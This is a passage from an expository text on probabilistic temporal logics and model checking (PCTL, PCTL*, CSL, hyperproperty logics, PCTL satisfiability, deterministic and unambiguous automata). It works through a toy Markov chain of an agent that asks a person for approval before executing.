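Here a is any atomic proposition, r is a rational number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ is a comparison such as ≥ or <. P⋈r[Φ] is true in a state s if p ⋈ r, where p is the probability that a run starting in s satisfies Φ. The *step-bounded until*, φ₁ U≤k φ₂, is the ordinary until, except that φ₂ must hold by position k. F≤k φ abbreviates "true U≤k φ". P≥r[G φ] abbreviates P≤1−r[F ¬φ], because the probability that φ always holds is at least r exactly when the probability that φ ever fails is at most 1 − r.

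Here are some PCTL formulas and the states of the agent in which they are true:

| Formula | Reading | True in |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.5[X execute] | the next state is "execute" with probability at least 0.5 | ask |
| P≥1[F execute] | execution comes almost surely | work, ask, execute |
| P≥0.9[F≤5 execute] | it comes within five steps with probability at least 0.9 | execute |
| P≥0.9[F≤6 execute] | it comes within six steps with probability at least 0.9 | work, ask, execute |
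| P≤0.02[F harm] | harm has probability at most 0.02 | work, ask, execute, done |

Step bounds let a requirement include a deadline. From "work", the probability of execution within five steps is about 0.82, and within six it is 1 − 0.45³, or about 0.91.

Some CTL formulas keep their meaning when their path quantifiers are replaced with probability bounds. EF φ is equivalent to P>0[F φ], because a run that reaches φ does so after a finite prefix, and every possible finite prefix has positive probability. Likewise, AG φ is equivalent to P≥1[G φ]. Other formulas change meaning. In "work", AF execute is false but P≥1[F execute] is true, and EG ¬execute is true but P>0[G ¬execute] is false.

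Ignoring runs of probability 0 can also make a formula easier to express. CTL cannot express F G p, for example. For p = ¬execute, the PCTL counterpart is

P≥1[F P≥1[G ¬execute]],

and it is true in "work", because the agent almost surely reaches "done" or "harm" and never executes after that. Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, notes that on finite Markov chains PCTL can express that p holds from some point on with probability 1. Almost every run ends up in a set of states that it cannot leave and keeps visiting all of them, so the run can satisfy F G p only if p holds throughout that set.

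### A bound inside the formula

PCTL does not contain probabilistic LTL. P≥0.8[F(ask ∧ X execute)] is not a PCTL formula, because the operator X has no bound of its own. Someone who wants to write it in PCTL has to put one there, which changes the meaning. Consider these two probabilities from "work":

| Expression | Value |
|---|---|
| P[F(ask ∧ X execute)] | 9/11, about 0.82 |
| P[F(ask ∧ P≥0.5[X execute])] | 0.9 |

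The LTL formula in the first row requires that the person approves an execution. Let x be the probability that the formula holds starting from "work". The agent asks with probability 0.9. It then gets approval with probability 0.5, or returns to "work" with probability 0.5 and again has probability x. Therefore x = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5x), and x = 9/11.

In the second row, P≥0.5[X execute] is a property of the state "ask", so it holds there whether or not the person goes on to approve. The whole formula therefore only requires that the agent reaches "ask". This happens with probability 0.9, because an agent that does not ask at the first step executes and never asks again. The difference, 0.9 − 9/11 = 9/110, is the probability that the agent asks at least once, gets only refusals, and finally executes without approval.

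A small change in the inner bound can also sharply change the second probability, but not the first, which has no such threshold. If we raise the bound from 0.5 to 0.51, no state satisfies P≥0.51[X execute], and the second probability drops from 0.9 to 0.

Somebody who wants to know how often executions have approval should use the LTL formula. A bound inside the formula is the right tool for requirements about risk in a situation, such as

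P≥1[G(¬harm → P≤0.05[F harm])],

which states that as long as the agent has done no harm, its probability of ever doing harm stays at or below 5%. LTL cannot express this, because a single run contains only what happened, not how likely it was.

PCTL*, which Zimmermann credits to Aziz, Singhal and Balarin, allows both. Inside P⋈r[…] it accepts any LTL formula, and the basic statements of that formula may themselves be PCTL* state formulas with bounds of their own. In grammatical terms, run formulas become

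Φ ::= φ | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂,

where φ is a state formula. PCTL* thus contains PCTL and, on Markov chains, probabilistic LTL, just as CTL* contains CTL and LTL. Zimmermann's example is P≥0.99[G(q → F p)], for a system in which 99% of the runs answer every request.

All of these bounds allow a small share of bad runs, but they don't account for how badly a run fails. Under P≥0.99[G p], a run on which p fails once counts the same as a run on which p never holds. Zimmermann therefore adapts an idea that Tabuada and Neider developed for LTL, which uses five truth values instead of two. One means that G p holds, and the other four rank the ways it can fail, from mildest to worst: p fails only finitely often, p both fails and holds infinitely often, p holds only finitely often, or p never holds. An implication between an assumption and a guarantee is then fully true if the guarantee fails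 no more badly than the assumption. For example, if the environment violates the assumption a few times, the system may violate the guarantee a few times, but it can't keep violating it forever. Checking this robust version of PCTL on a Markov chain still takes polynomial time.

### Continuous time

The bound in F≤6 execute counts steps. CSL (continuous stochastic logic) resembles PCTL but describes continuous-time Markov chains, in which the system stays in each state for a random, exponentially distributed time. Its until operator can take an interval of real time instead of a number of steps. For example, if the person takes four hours on average to answer a question, the probability of an answer within 24 hours is 1 − e⁻⁶, or about 0.998, so a state in which a question is waiting satisfies P≥0.99[F≤24 answer], with time in hours. CSL also has a steady-state operator S. S≥0.95[available]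 requires the system to be available with a long-run probability of at least 0.95. This is useful for servers and power supplies, which have no final state and whose availability at any one moment matters less than their long-run availability.

### Comparing several runs

A formula such as P≥0.99[φ] compares the probability of one set of runs with a chosen constant. Some requirements, especially in security, have no such constant. Suppose a program receives secret and public inputs and produces public outputs, and an observer should learn nothing about the secret. The probabilities of the outputs must then stay the same when only the secret changes, so no single run or probability can violate the requirement.

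*Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Carelli and Finkbeiner, 2026) defines a *hyperproperty* as a property that relates several runs of a system. The best-known logic for probabilistic hyperproperties, HyperPCTL, adds quantifiers over states to PCTL. It can require that any two initial states differing only in a secret produce the same distribution of outputs. But this protects only secrets that the system has at the start. A program that receives a password at step 5 and prints it at step 6 could pass, because its outputs do not depend on its initial state.

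Carelli and Finkbeiner's logic, DTL, can require secrecy at every step because it has conditional probabilities. Let h be the secret input, l the public input and o the public output. The requirement is

P[G(P[X o | h, l, o so far] = P[X o | l, o so far])] = 1.

In almost every run, at every position, someone who knows the history of the public inputs and outputs cannot predict the next output any better by also learning the history of the secret inputs.

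DTL can also condition on a complete infinite run of one component. For instance, it can express that with probability above 0.1, the environment behaves in such a way that the system then fails with probability above 0.4. The usual definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), does not work here, because a complete run of the environment typically has probability 0. Carelli and Finkbeiner instead use *disintegration*, a construction from measure theory that defines conditional probabilities in such cases. For example, suppose we choose a point uniformly from a square and learn that its first coordinate is exactly 0.3, an event of probability 0. The second coordinate should still be uniformly distributed, and disintegration gives that answer for almost every value of the first coordinate. On infinite runs, the conditional probability is the limit of the ordinary conditional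 probabilities given longer and longer prefixes.

Because DTL is so expressive, no algorithm can check every DTL formula on a finite Markov chain. Carelli and Finkbeiner found two fragments that algorithms can check. One allows equations between probabilities and comparisons with 1, which is enough for the secrecy requirement, and checking it takes polynomial time. The other allows only comparisons with 0 and 1, and the time needed to check it can be a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of the formula's quantifiers.

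On MDPs, even HyperPCTL is undecidable. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, therefore studied simpler relations between probabilities. One of their examples is von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one. It draws two random bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. If every bit is 0 with the same probability p, the outcomes 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the method is fair. Gerlach and colleagues asked what happens if this probability can vary from bit to bit between 0.59 and 0.61. They modelled the choice as a policy in an MDP and required that, under every policy, the probabilities of ending with 01 and with 10 differ by at most ε. Using their program, they found that this is false for ε = 0 and true for ε = 0.1. The worst policy alternates between 0.61 and 0.59, which gives probabilities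 of about 0.521 for 01 and 0.479 for 10.

This requirement is easier to check than most hyperproperties because, once the policy is fixed, a checker can compute each probability on the original MDP. More general formulas require the checker to compare the states of several copies of the model step by step. Many of the simpler relations take polynomial time to check, although some become hard when a formula has many different target sets. On benchmarks within their fragment, Gerlach and colleagues' method was orders of magnitude faster than tools for the general logics.

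### Can all the requirements hold together?

Model checking tests whether a given model satisfies a formula, whereas a formula is *satisfiable* if any model satisfies it. Designers should check that the conjunction of all their requirements is satisfiable before they build a system, because if it isn't, the requirements contradict each other. A formula is *valid* if every model satisfies it, or equivalently, if its negation is unsatisfiable.

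The automata used in model checking can also decide whether an LTL formula is satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its Büchi automaton has an accepting run, and the same search for a loop checks whether one exists.

It is also decidable whether some Markov chain satisfies a given set of probabilistic LTL requirements. For example, P≥0.95[F done] and P≥0.1[G ¬done] cannot both hold, because no run satisfies both LTL formulas, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, while the bounds require at least 1.05. Each of n LTL formulas is either true or false of a run, which gives at most 2ⁿ combinations. For each choice of the atomic propositions true in the initial state, an LTL satisfiability check finds the combinations that some run achieves. Linear programming then determines whether some probability distribution over these combinations meets all the bounds. If so, the requirements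 hold in a Markov chain that branches once at the start and then follows a fixed run on each branch.

Nested bounds destroy this simple picture. Take the formula

P>0[G(¬execute ∧ P>0[F execute])],

which states that with positive probability the agent never executes although execution remains possible throughout. The agent whose approvals have probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on satisfies it. No finite Markov chain does, because there the runs on which something remains possible forever but never happens have total probability 0. In CTL and many other non-probabilistic logics, every satisfiable formula has a finite model whose size one can bound in advance. PCTL lacks this property.

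For about thirty years, nobody knew whether PCTL satisfiability was decidable. In *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024), Chodil and Kučera proved that it is undecidable, both in general and when models must be finite. In *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable* (2025), they showed that the general problem remains undecidable even if F and G are the only temporal operators.

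Their proofs turn a *counter machine* into a PCTL formula. A counter machine is a short program with two counters, each holding a whole number of any size. Its instructions can increase a counter, decrease it, or test whether it is 0, which is enough to carry out any computation. In a nondeterministic machine, some instructions allow a choice of which instruction to run next. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of choices makes the machine execute a particular instruction infinitely often, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether such a sequence exists.

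In a model of the formula, certain states represent the successive configurations of the machine. An atomic proposition records the current instruction. The counters are harder, because they can grow without limit while the formula contains only finitely many atomic propositions. Chodil and Kučera store the value of a counter in a pair of probabilities instead. In the 2024 construction these are v₁, the probability that the next state satisfies a, and v₂, the probability that it satisfies b. A fixed pair represents 0, and adding 1 to the counter changes (v₁, v₂) to

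((1 − q) / (1 − v₁), v₂(1 − q) / (1 − v₁)),

where q is a constant. If q = 13/16 and (1/2, 1/2) represents 0, then (3/8, 3/16) represents 1, (3/10, 9/160) represents 2, and so on.

The formula now has to force the next configuration to carry the right pair. This is difficult because a PCTL formula constrains probabilities only as averages over possible futures. If we replaced a state that has the correct pair with several copies whose pairs are all wrong but average to the correct one, the bounds in earlier states would still hold. Chodil and Kučera prevent this by choosing pairs that, as points in the plane, are all corners of one convex region, and by adding conditions that keep the pairs of all relevant states inside it. A corner is not an average of other points in the region, so every copy must carry the correct pair. A single probability would not be enough to store the counter, because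 a convex region on a line is an interval, which has only two corners, and the counter needs infinitely many.

The general problem is *highly* undecidable, which makes it harder than the halting problem. A program can confirm that another program halts by running it until it does, but no program can confirm all the satisfiable PCTL formulas, or all the valid ones, without wrongly confirming others. Even a hypothetical computer that could solve the halting problem could not decide whether a PCTL formula is satisfiable or whether it is valid. PCTL therefore has no sound and complete proof system, meaning a set of rules that proves all the valid formulas and no others. If it had one, a program could confirm every valid formula eventually by listing all the proofs.

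For any fixed number of states, an algorithm can decide whether a formula has a model, because the question reduces to one about real numbers, with the transition probabilities as unknowns. A program can therefore look for a model with one state, then two, then three. It will find a finite model if one exists, but otherwise it may search forever, because there is no general rule for when to stop. Chodil and Kučera constructed a formula containing two adjustable numbers, x and y, whose smallest finite model can be made arbitrarily large by changing them. Only these numbers change, so the number of operators in a formula does not limit how many states the program may have to try.

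Someone with a list of PCTL requirements can thus prove them consistent by finding a model, and may be able to prove a particular contradiction by hand, but no program can settle every case. Satisfiability is decidable in exponential time if the only probability bounds allowed are =0, >0, =1 and <1. Finite satisfiability is also decidable if every requirement concerns only a limited number of steps, and it is decidable for several fragments built from F and G with restrictions on how they combine. Requirements written by people rarely encode counter machines, so the undecidability proof does not show that ordinary lists are hard to check.

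It also does not affect model checking, because checking a PCTL formula on a given finite Markov chain takes polynomial time. But if the designers have an MDP and want a single policy under which a PCTL formula holds, the problem is undecidable in general, though it is decidable for some formulas whose only probability bounds are 0 and 1.

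## How is the probability of a formula computed on a Markov chain?

A PCTL checker works through a formula from the inside out, as the CTL labelling algorithm does. When it reaches a subformula P⋈r[Φ], it has already determined which states satisfy the parts of Φ. It then computes the probability of Φ from every state and labels the states where this probability meets the bound. For X φ, the probability from a state is the total probability of its steps into states where φ is true. For the until operator, the checker solves a system of equations, and a checker for full LTL eventually solves equations of the same kind.

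### The equations for "until"

Let x(s) be the probability that a run starting in state s satisfies φ U ψ. If ψ is true in s, then x(s) = 1. If φ and ψ are both false there, then x(s) = 0. In any other state, the run satisfies φ U ψ exactly when the rest of the run, from the next state onwards, satisfies it. So

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum is over all states s′.

These equations can have more than one solution. For F done, the equation for "harm" is x(harm) = x(harm), which is true of any number. The CTL equation for EF done had a superfluous solution for the same reason. Kwiatkowska and Parker remove the ambiguity by first finding the states whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. This takes two searches of the chain's graph:

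- Start from the states where ψ is true and step backwards through states where φ is true. Every state that this search misses has probability 0.
- Start from the states with probability 0 and step backwards through states where ψ is false. Every state that this search misses has probability 1.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give a short proof that the linear equations for the remaining states have exactly one solution. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities among the remaining states, and let d be the difference between two solutions. Then d = Td, so d = Tᵏd for every k. The entries of Tᵏ are the probabilities of still being among the remaining states after k steps. They approach 0 as k grows, because a run can leave the remaining states from any of them, so d = 0.

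For the agent and F done, "harm" has probability 0 and "done" has probability 1. That leaves three equations:

- x(work) = 0.9 x(ask) + 0.1 x(execute)
- x(ask) = 0.5 x(work) + 0.5 x(execute)
- x(execute) = 0.98

The solution is 0.98 for all three states, since every route to completion passes through one execution.

A tutorial by Baier, Katoen and Parker has a less obvious example, Knuth's method for simulating a die with a fair coin. The method tosses the coin repeatedly and moves through seven intermediate states until it stops at one of the six faces. Only three of the seven states can still lead to a six, so the others get probability 0. The equations for the three are

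x₁ = ½ x₂, x₂ = ½ x₃, x₃ = ½ x₂ + ½,

where the first state is the start and the last term stands for a direct step to the six. The solution is x₁ = 1/6, x₂ = 1/3 and x₃ = 2/3, so a six comes up as often as it should.

The time needed to check a PCTL formula grows linearly with its length and polynomially with the number of states. If all bounds in the formula are 0 or 1, the graph searches are enough, so there are no rounding errors. For other bounds, the checker has to solve the equations. On large chains it usually solves them approximately, and a later section examines the resulting errors.

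### Step bounds

The checker computes the probability of a step-bounded until such as F≤k execute iteratively, without graph search or equation solving. For k = 0, the probability is 1 in "execute" and 0 in the states before it. To increase k by one, the checker applies the right-hand side of the equations once, which amounts to multiplying by the transition matrix. For example, the probability of reaching "execute" from "work" within three steps is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the probability of reaching it from "ask" within two steps.

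| Steps k | From work | From ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.595 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.899 |
| 6 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

A bound of k takes k multiplications. This is cheap for six steps but slow for a deadline of a billion.

### Where runs end up

Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula such as G F p depends on what the run does in the long term. A *bottom component* of a Markov chain is a set of states that are all reachable from one another and that a run cannot leave. The agent's chain has two, {done} and {harm}. In every finite Markov chain, a run almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often.

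First, every state can reach a bottom component. If all the states reachable from a state s can get back to s, they form a bottom component. If not, we can move to one that can't get back. Fewer states are reachable from there, because s no longer is, so repeating this step must eventually stop, and it can only stop in a bottom component.

Let n be the number of states. From each state, a run has some positive probability of entering a bottom component within n steps. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities, which is positive because there are finitely many states. A run that is still outside has probability at least p of entering a bottom component in the next n steps, so the probability that it is still outside after kn steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 0. For the agent, two steps are enough, because it reaches "done" or "harm" within two steps with probability 0.1 from "work"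 and 0.5 from "ask". The probability that it is still unfinished after 2k steps is therefore at most 0.9ᵏ.

The same argument applies to any state t in a bottom component. From every state in the component, a run reaches t within n steps with at least some fixed positive probability, so it almost surely visits t. The same holds after each visit, so the run almost surely visits t infinitely often. *Verifying ω-Regular Properties of Markov Chains* (Bustan, Rubin and Vardi, 2004) uses a stronger version, in which the run also follows every finite path of the component infinitely often.

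The proof needs finitely many states because an infinite chain may have no smallest probability p, as with the person whose approvals become less and less likely.

Some formulas depend only on a run's long-run behaviour. A run that enters a bottom component almost surely satisfies G F p if p is true in at least one state of the component, and doesn't satisfy G F p otherwise. It almost surely satisfies F G p if and only if p is true in every state of the component. So the probability of G F p is the probability of reaching a bottom component with a state where p is true, which can be computed with the equations for "until".

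The probability of F(ask ∧ X execute), which requires an approved execution, is harder to compute. A run that ends in "done" may or may not have had approval, and the component {done} does not show which, so the checker uses an automaton to record approval.

### Why the automaton must not guess

The Büchi automata used in classical LTL checking can be nondeterministic, meaning that they can have several possible moves on the same input. An automaton for F(ask ∧ X execute), for example, could start in state 0 and, whenever it reads "ask", either stay there or move to state 1, which represents a guess that "execute" comes next. If it then reads "execute", it moves to an accepting state and stays there. If it reads anything else, that run fails. A classical checker searches for any path with an accepting run, so wrong guesses don't affect the result.

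The automaton's nondeterministic choices cause a problem when the system has probabilities. From the pair (ask, 0), the product can move to "work" or "execute", and in each case the automaton may be in state 0 or state 1. The chain assigns probability 0.5 to "work" and 0.5 to "execute", but nothing determines how to divide these probabilities between the automaton's two states. If each of the four pairs gets the full 0.5, the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1, so the product is no longer a Markov chain.

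Treating the guess as an action and the product as an MDP gives the wrong probability. The automaton's definition allows guesses that depend on the future, but a policy has to guess before the person has replied. The best policy guesses, at the first question, that approval will follow, and it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The true probability of an approved execution is 9/11, or about 0.82.

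### Deterministic Rabin automata

The standard solution is a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one possible move for every input. Deterministic Büchi automata are too weak, because some LTL formulas, such as F G p, have no equivalent one. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy F G p. After any finite sequence of states, it would have to visit an accepting state if p stayed true from then on, because that run satisfies F G p. We could therefore build a run by keeping p true until the automaton visits an accepting state, making p false for one state, and repeating these two steps forever. The automaton would accept this run because it visits accepting states infinitely often, but p fails infinitely often, which contradicts F G p.

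*Deterministic Rabin automata* have a richer acceptance condition, made up of one or more pairs (L, U) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and U infinitely often. An automaton for F G p needs only two states, one it enters whenever p is true and one it enters whenever p is false. U contains the state for true and L contains the state for false. If L is empty, the same automaton accepts the runs that satisfy G F p. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton.

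To compute the probability of an LTL formula φ on a Markov chain, a checker then takes four steps:

1. Translate φ into a deterministic Rabin automaton.
2. Form the product of the chain and the automaton.
3. Find the bottom components of the product and classify each one as accepting or rejecting.
4. Compute the probability of reaching an accepting component.

In this product, each state is a pair (s, q), where s is the chain's current state and q is the automaton's state just *after* reading s. The earlier product for classical checking used the automaton's state just before. The step from (s, q) to (s′, q′) has probability P(s, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads s′, and 0 otherwise. Because the automaton has only one possible move each time it reads a state, the probabilities out of each pair add up to 1, so the product is a Markov chain. It behaves like the original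 chain, except that its states also record the information about the path so far that is needed to check the formula.

A run of the product almost surely enters a bottom component and visits every state in it infinitely often. The automaton states that occur infinitely often are then exactly those in the component. So the component is accepting if, for some pair (L, U), it contains no L-state and at least one U-state. Almost all runs that enter an accepting component satisfy φ, and almost all other runs violate it.

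The method also covers PCTL*, where an LTL formula may contain further probability bounds. The checker evaluates the innermost bounds first and replaces each with a new atomic proposition, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula.

### The approved execution, step by step

An automaton for F(ask ∧ X execute) needs three states. It starts in q₀ and moves as follows:

| State | Meaning | On "ask" | On "execute" | On anything else |
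|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no approved execution yet, not just after a question | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ | no approved execution yet, just after a question | q₁ | q₂ | q₀ |
| q₂ | an approved execution has happened | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

The automaton has one acceptance pair, with L empty and U = {q₂}. It records that a question has just occurred and reads the next state to determine whether an execution follows, instead of guessing in advance.

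The five states of the agent and the three of the automaton make 15 pairs, but only eight are reachable from the initial pair (work, q₀):

| Pair | Next pairs |
|---|---|
| (work, q₀) | (ask, q₁) with 0.9, (execute, q₀) with 0.1 |
| (ask, q₁) | (work, q₀) with 0.5, (execute, q₂) with 0.5 |
| (execute, q₀) | (done, q₀) with 0.98, (harm, q₀) with 0.02 |
| (execute, q₂) | (done, q₂) with 0.98, (harm, q₂) with 0.02 |
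| (done, q₀), (harm, q₀), (done, q₂), (harm, q₂) | itself with 1 |

The last four pairs are the bottom components. The two with q₂ are accepting, and the two with q₀ are rejecting. The agent's component {done} has split in two, depending on whether the execution had approval.

From (execute, q₂), the probability of reaching an accepting component is 1, and from (execute, q₀) it is 0. Writing p(work) and p(ask) for the probabilities from the first two pairs, we get

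p(work) = 0.9 p(ask) and p(ask) = 0.5 + 0.5 p(work).

The solution is p(work) = 9/11, as calculated earlier without an automaton, and p(ask) = 10/11.

The component (harm, q₂) is accepting because the formula requires only approval, not a good outcome. The checker can find the probability of an approved execution that does no harm by counting only (done, q₂) in the same product, which gives 0.98 × 9/11, or about 0.80.

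### An agent that keeps working

So far the agent has carried out one task and stopped. Suppose instead that it takes on task after task, so that "done" leads back to "work" with probability 1. A run can now reach "harm" from "work", "ask", "execute" or "done", and it can never leave "harm", so {harm} is the only bottom component. A run therefore ends there with probability 1, and the probability of G ¬harm drops from 0.98 to 0.

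The agent is no more dangerous in any single task than before. An agent that did harm once in a billion executions would also get probability 0, because even a tiny recurring risk almost surely leads to harm over an infinite run. Without a time limit, we can't use the formula to distinguish the two agents.

A finite horizon can distinguish agents with different risks of harm per task. If an agent has a 0.02 risk of harm per task, the probability that it completes 50 tasks without harm is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. For an agent with a one-in-a-billion risk, it is 0.99999995. To keep the probability of any harm in 50 tasks below 1%, the risk per task must be below about 0.0002, a hundredth of the first agent's.

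Requirements that need only one success, by contrast, become more likely to be met over an endless horizon. The probability that the agent ever has an approved execution rises from 0.82 to about 0.996 because the agent gets many chances. This probability is a poor measure of how often the agent acts without approval.

Whoever writes the requirement should therefore choose a horizon that matches how the system will be used, such as the number of tasks the agent will do before its next review. If a hundred copies are running, the total includes the tasks of every copy. A bound such as G≤200 ¬harm counts steps, and a task with many refusals takes more steps than one with none. To count tasks instead, one can add a counter to the state, as in "work, 17 tasks done", which makes the chain about 50 times as large for a horizon of 50 tasks.

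If there is no natural horizon, a bound on the immediate risk may be more useful. The PCTL formula

P≥1[G(¬harm → P≤0.02[X harm])]

requires that the probability of harm in the next step never exceeds 2%. It is true of the agent whether it stops after one task or goes on forever.

### What determinism costs

The automaton for an approved execution is small, but in the worst case, the size of a deterministic Rabin automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Translating the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, as in classical LTL checking, adds one exponential, and making that automaton deterministic adds the second.

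The textbook way to make an automaton on finite words deterministic is the *subset construction*. Each state of the new automaton stands for the set of states the original could be in, depending on its guesses, so an automaton with m states can produce 2ᵐ sets. For infinite runs, these sets don't contain enough information. Büchi acceptance requires a single sequence of guesses that visits accepting states infinitely often, but a set shows only that some sequence is in an accepting state now, and the next visit may belong to a different sequence. Researchers worked for about 20 years on constructions that track the missing information, and Courcoubetis and Yannakakis describe most of the results as very complex, with a doubly or triply exponential blow-up. In 1988 Safra found one that needs only 2^O(m log m) states.

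No construction can avoid the double exponential for every formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork, 2026) uses a known example that can be pictured as a check on approval codes. The run lists any number of n-bit codes, followed by a marker and one more code, and the formula requires this last code to be on the list. An LTL formula of length quadratic in n can express this. But when a deterministic automaton reaches the marker, its state must record exactly which codes were on the list, because any code may come next. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes, which is more than four billion when n is five.

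A nondeterministic automaton can guess which entry on the list will match and remember only that one.

### Rewriting the formula and the chain together

The first general algorithm for the problem, from a 1985 paper by Vardi, was slower still, with a bound of triply exponential time in the length of the formula. According to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, the paper also contained a shortcut that would have removed one exponential, but Vardi later found an error in it. In 1986 two teams (Pnueli and Zuck, and Vardi and Wolper) found singly exponential algorithms for a restricted form of LTL. That form can express everything that LTL can, but the known translations from LTL into it could make a formula grow by a tower of exponentials.

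Courcoubetis and Yannakakis handle full LTL on Markov chains in single exponential time without using automata. They replace an innermost temporal subformula with a new atomic proposition and change the chain so that the proposition is true exactly where the subformula was. This keeps the probability of the whole formula the same. They repeat this until no temporal operators are left.

Take F(ask ∧ X execute) again. The innermost temporal subformula is X execute, and its probability is 0.1 from "work", 0.5 from "ask" and 0 elsewhere. Since it may turn out either way from "work" and "ask", the method splits each of these states into two copies. On runs from work⁺ and ask⁺, the next state is "execute", and on runs from work⁻ and ask⁻, it is not. The new transition probabilities are the old ones *conditional* on that outcome:

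| State | Next states |
|---|---|
| work⁺ | execute (1) |
| work⁻ | ask⁺ (0.5), ask⁻ (0.5) |
| ask⁺ | execute (1) |
| ask⁻ | work⁺ (0.1), work⁻ (0.9) |

The states "execute", "done" and "harm" keep their transitions. The chain starts in work⁺ with probability 0.1 and in work⁻ with probability 0.9. If we ignore the plus and minus signs, its runs have the same probabilities as before. We replace X execute with a new proposition a, which is true in work⁺ and ask⁺. The formula becomes F(ask ∧ a), which is true of a run if it reaches ask⁺.

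The next rewriting step removes F, using the equations for "until". Let y be the probability of reaching ask⁺ from work⁻. The run moves directly to ask⁺ with probability 0.5. Otherwise it goes to ask⁻, from which it returns to work⁻ with probability 0.9. So y = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × y, which gives y = 10/11. From work⁺, the run goes straight to "execute" and never reaches ask⁺. The answer is 0.9 × 10/11 = 9/11, as before.

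The copies contain guesses about the future, like the states of a nondeterministic automaton. But the chain's transitions select each guess with the right probability and then allow only continuations that make it true. So no guess fails, and the result is still a Markov chain.

Each step at most doubles the chain, so k temporal operators enlarge it by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. To find out whether a formula φ has probability 1 on a chain M, the checker needs only the graph of the final chain, and the total time is proportional to

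|M| × 2^|φ|.

Deciding whether a formula holds with probability one takes time linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula, as in classical LTL checking. Computing the exact probability requires solving linear equations at each step, so the time becomes polynomial in the size of the model and remains exponential in the length of the formula.

The computation can use much less memory than the final chain would fill, because it doesn't have to store the whole chain. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show how to generate the chain's states and steps one at a time as needed, in space polynomial in the size of the formula and polylogarithmic in the size of the model. Vardi had already proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so deciding whether an LTL formula has probability 1 on a Markov chain is PSPACE-complete. LTL model checking without probabilities is in the same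 complexity class, but the probabilistic problem is harder on MDPs, as the next section explains.

The method works operator by operator, so it applies only to LTL and similar logics with known rewriting steps. Büchi automata can express properties that LTL cannot, such as that p is true at every even position, whatever happens at the odd ones. Properties that a Büchi automaton can express are called *ω-regular*. Industrial specification languages such as PSL can express all of them, which motivated the work of Bustan and colleagues. They start from alternating automata, which are easy to obtain from such languages and may require several sequences of moves to succeed at once. Their algorithm checks whether an ω-regular property has probability 1 within the same complexity bounds as for LTL.

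### Unambiguous automata

A checker can use an *unambiguous* automaton instead of a deterministic one. An unambiguous automaton may have several possible moves at each step, but at most one sequence of moves accepts any given run.

The guessing automaton for an approved execution has this property on the runs of the original agent. The agent executes at most once, so only a guess at the question just before that execution can succeed. Let v(s) be the probability that the automaton accepts a run from s if it begins in state 0. When it reads "ask", it can stay in state 0, which succeeds with probability 0.5 v(work), or guess that an execution comes next, which succeeds with probability 0.5. No run makes both choices succeed, so we can add the two numbers:

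v(ask) = 0.5 v(work) + 0.5 and v(work) = 0.9 v(ask).

These equations are the same as those of the deterministic method, so their solution is also 9/11. The sum would be wrong for the agent that takes task after task, because a run may contain many approved executions and the equations would count the run once for each. The automaton would need an extra state so that only the guess about the first approved execution could succeed.

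Every LTL formula has an unambiguous Büchi automaton of at most singly exponential size, and computing the probability that a Markov chain satisfies the property expressed by such an automaton takes polynomial time. Baier and colleagues cite earlier work for both results, which together give a singly exponential method based on automata.

### Automata families

A *family of deterministic finite automata* represents an ω-regular property using only automata that read finite words. This works because two ω-regular properties are the same if they agree on all runs that consist of a finite beginning u and a finite loop v repeated forever. The *leading automaton* reads u and ends in some state q. Each state has its own *progress automaton*, which reads v. The family accepts the pair (u, v) if v takes the leading automaton from q back to q and q's progress automaton accepts v. For example, G F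 p needs a leading automaton with only one state, whose progress automaton accepts every loop on which p is true at least once.

One can divide a run into a beginning and a loop in many ways. A family is *saturated* if it gives the same answer for every division in which the loop returns the leading automaton to the state in which the loop began. Saturated families can be exponentially smaller than deterministic Rabin automata.

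It isn't obvious that such families can be used to compute probabilities, because only countably many runs end in a repeating loop, and on a chain that keeps making random choices, these runs have total probability 0. Baier and colleagues solved this problem with an algorithm that forms the product of the chain with the leading automaton and finds its bottom components. In each component, the algorithm picks any pair (s, q) and follows the chain from s together with the leading automaton from q and the progress automaton for q. The component is good if the run, from every point it can reach, can still return to (s, q) with the progress automaton in an accepting state. Saturation guarantees that the choice of pair makes no difference. The probability of the property is the probability of reaching a good component, and the computation takes polynomial time.

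For LTL, this doesn't remove the double exponential. In the example with approval codes, different lists allow different continuations, so the leading automaton must again be in a different state for each list. Baier and colleagues therefore also define families with restricted nondeterminism, where the leading automaton can be nondeterministic and the progress automata are unambiguous. These families need only a single exponential for LTL. They can also be far smaller than unambiguous Büchi automata. For one sequence of properties, the family has a leading automaton with n + 1 states and a progress automaton with two states, while every unambiguous Büchi automaton has at least 2ⁿ − 1 states.

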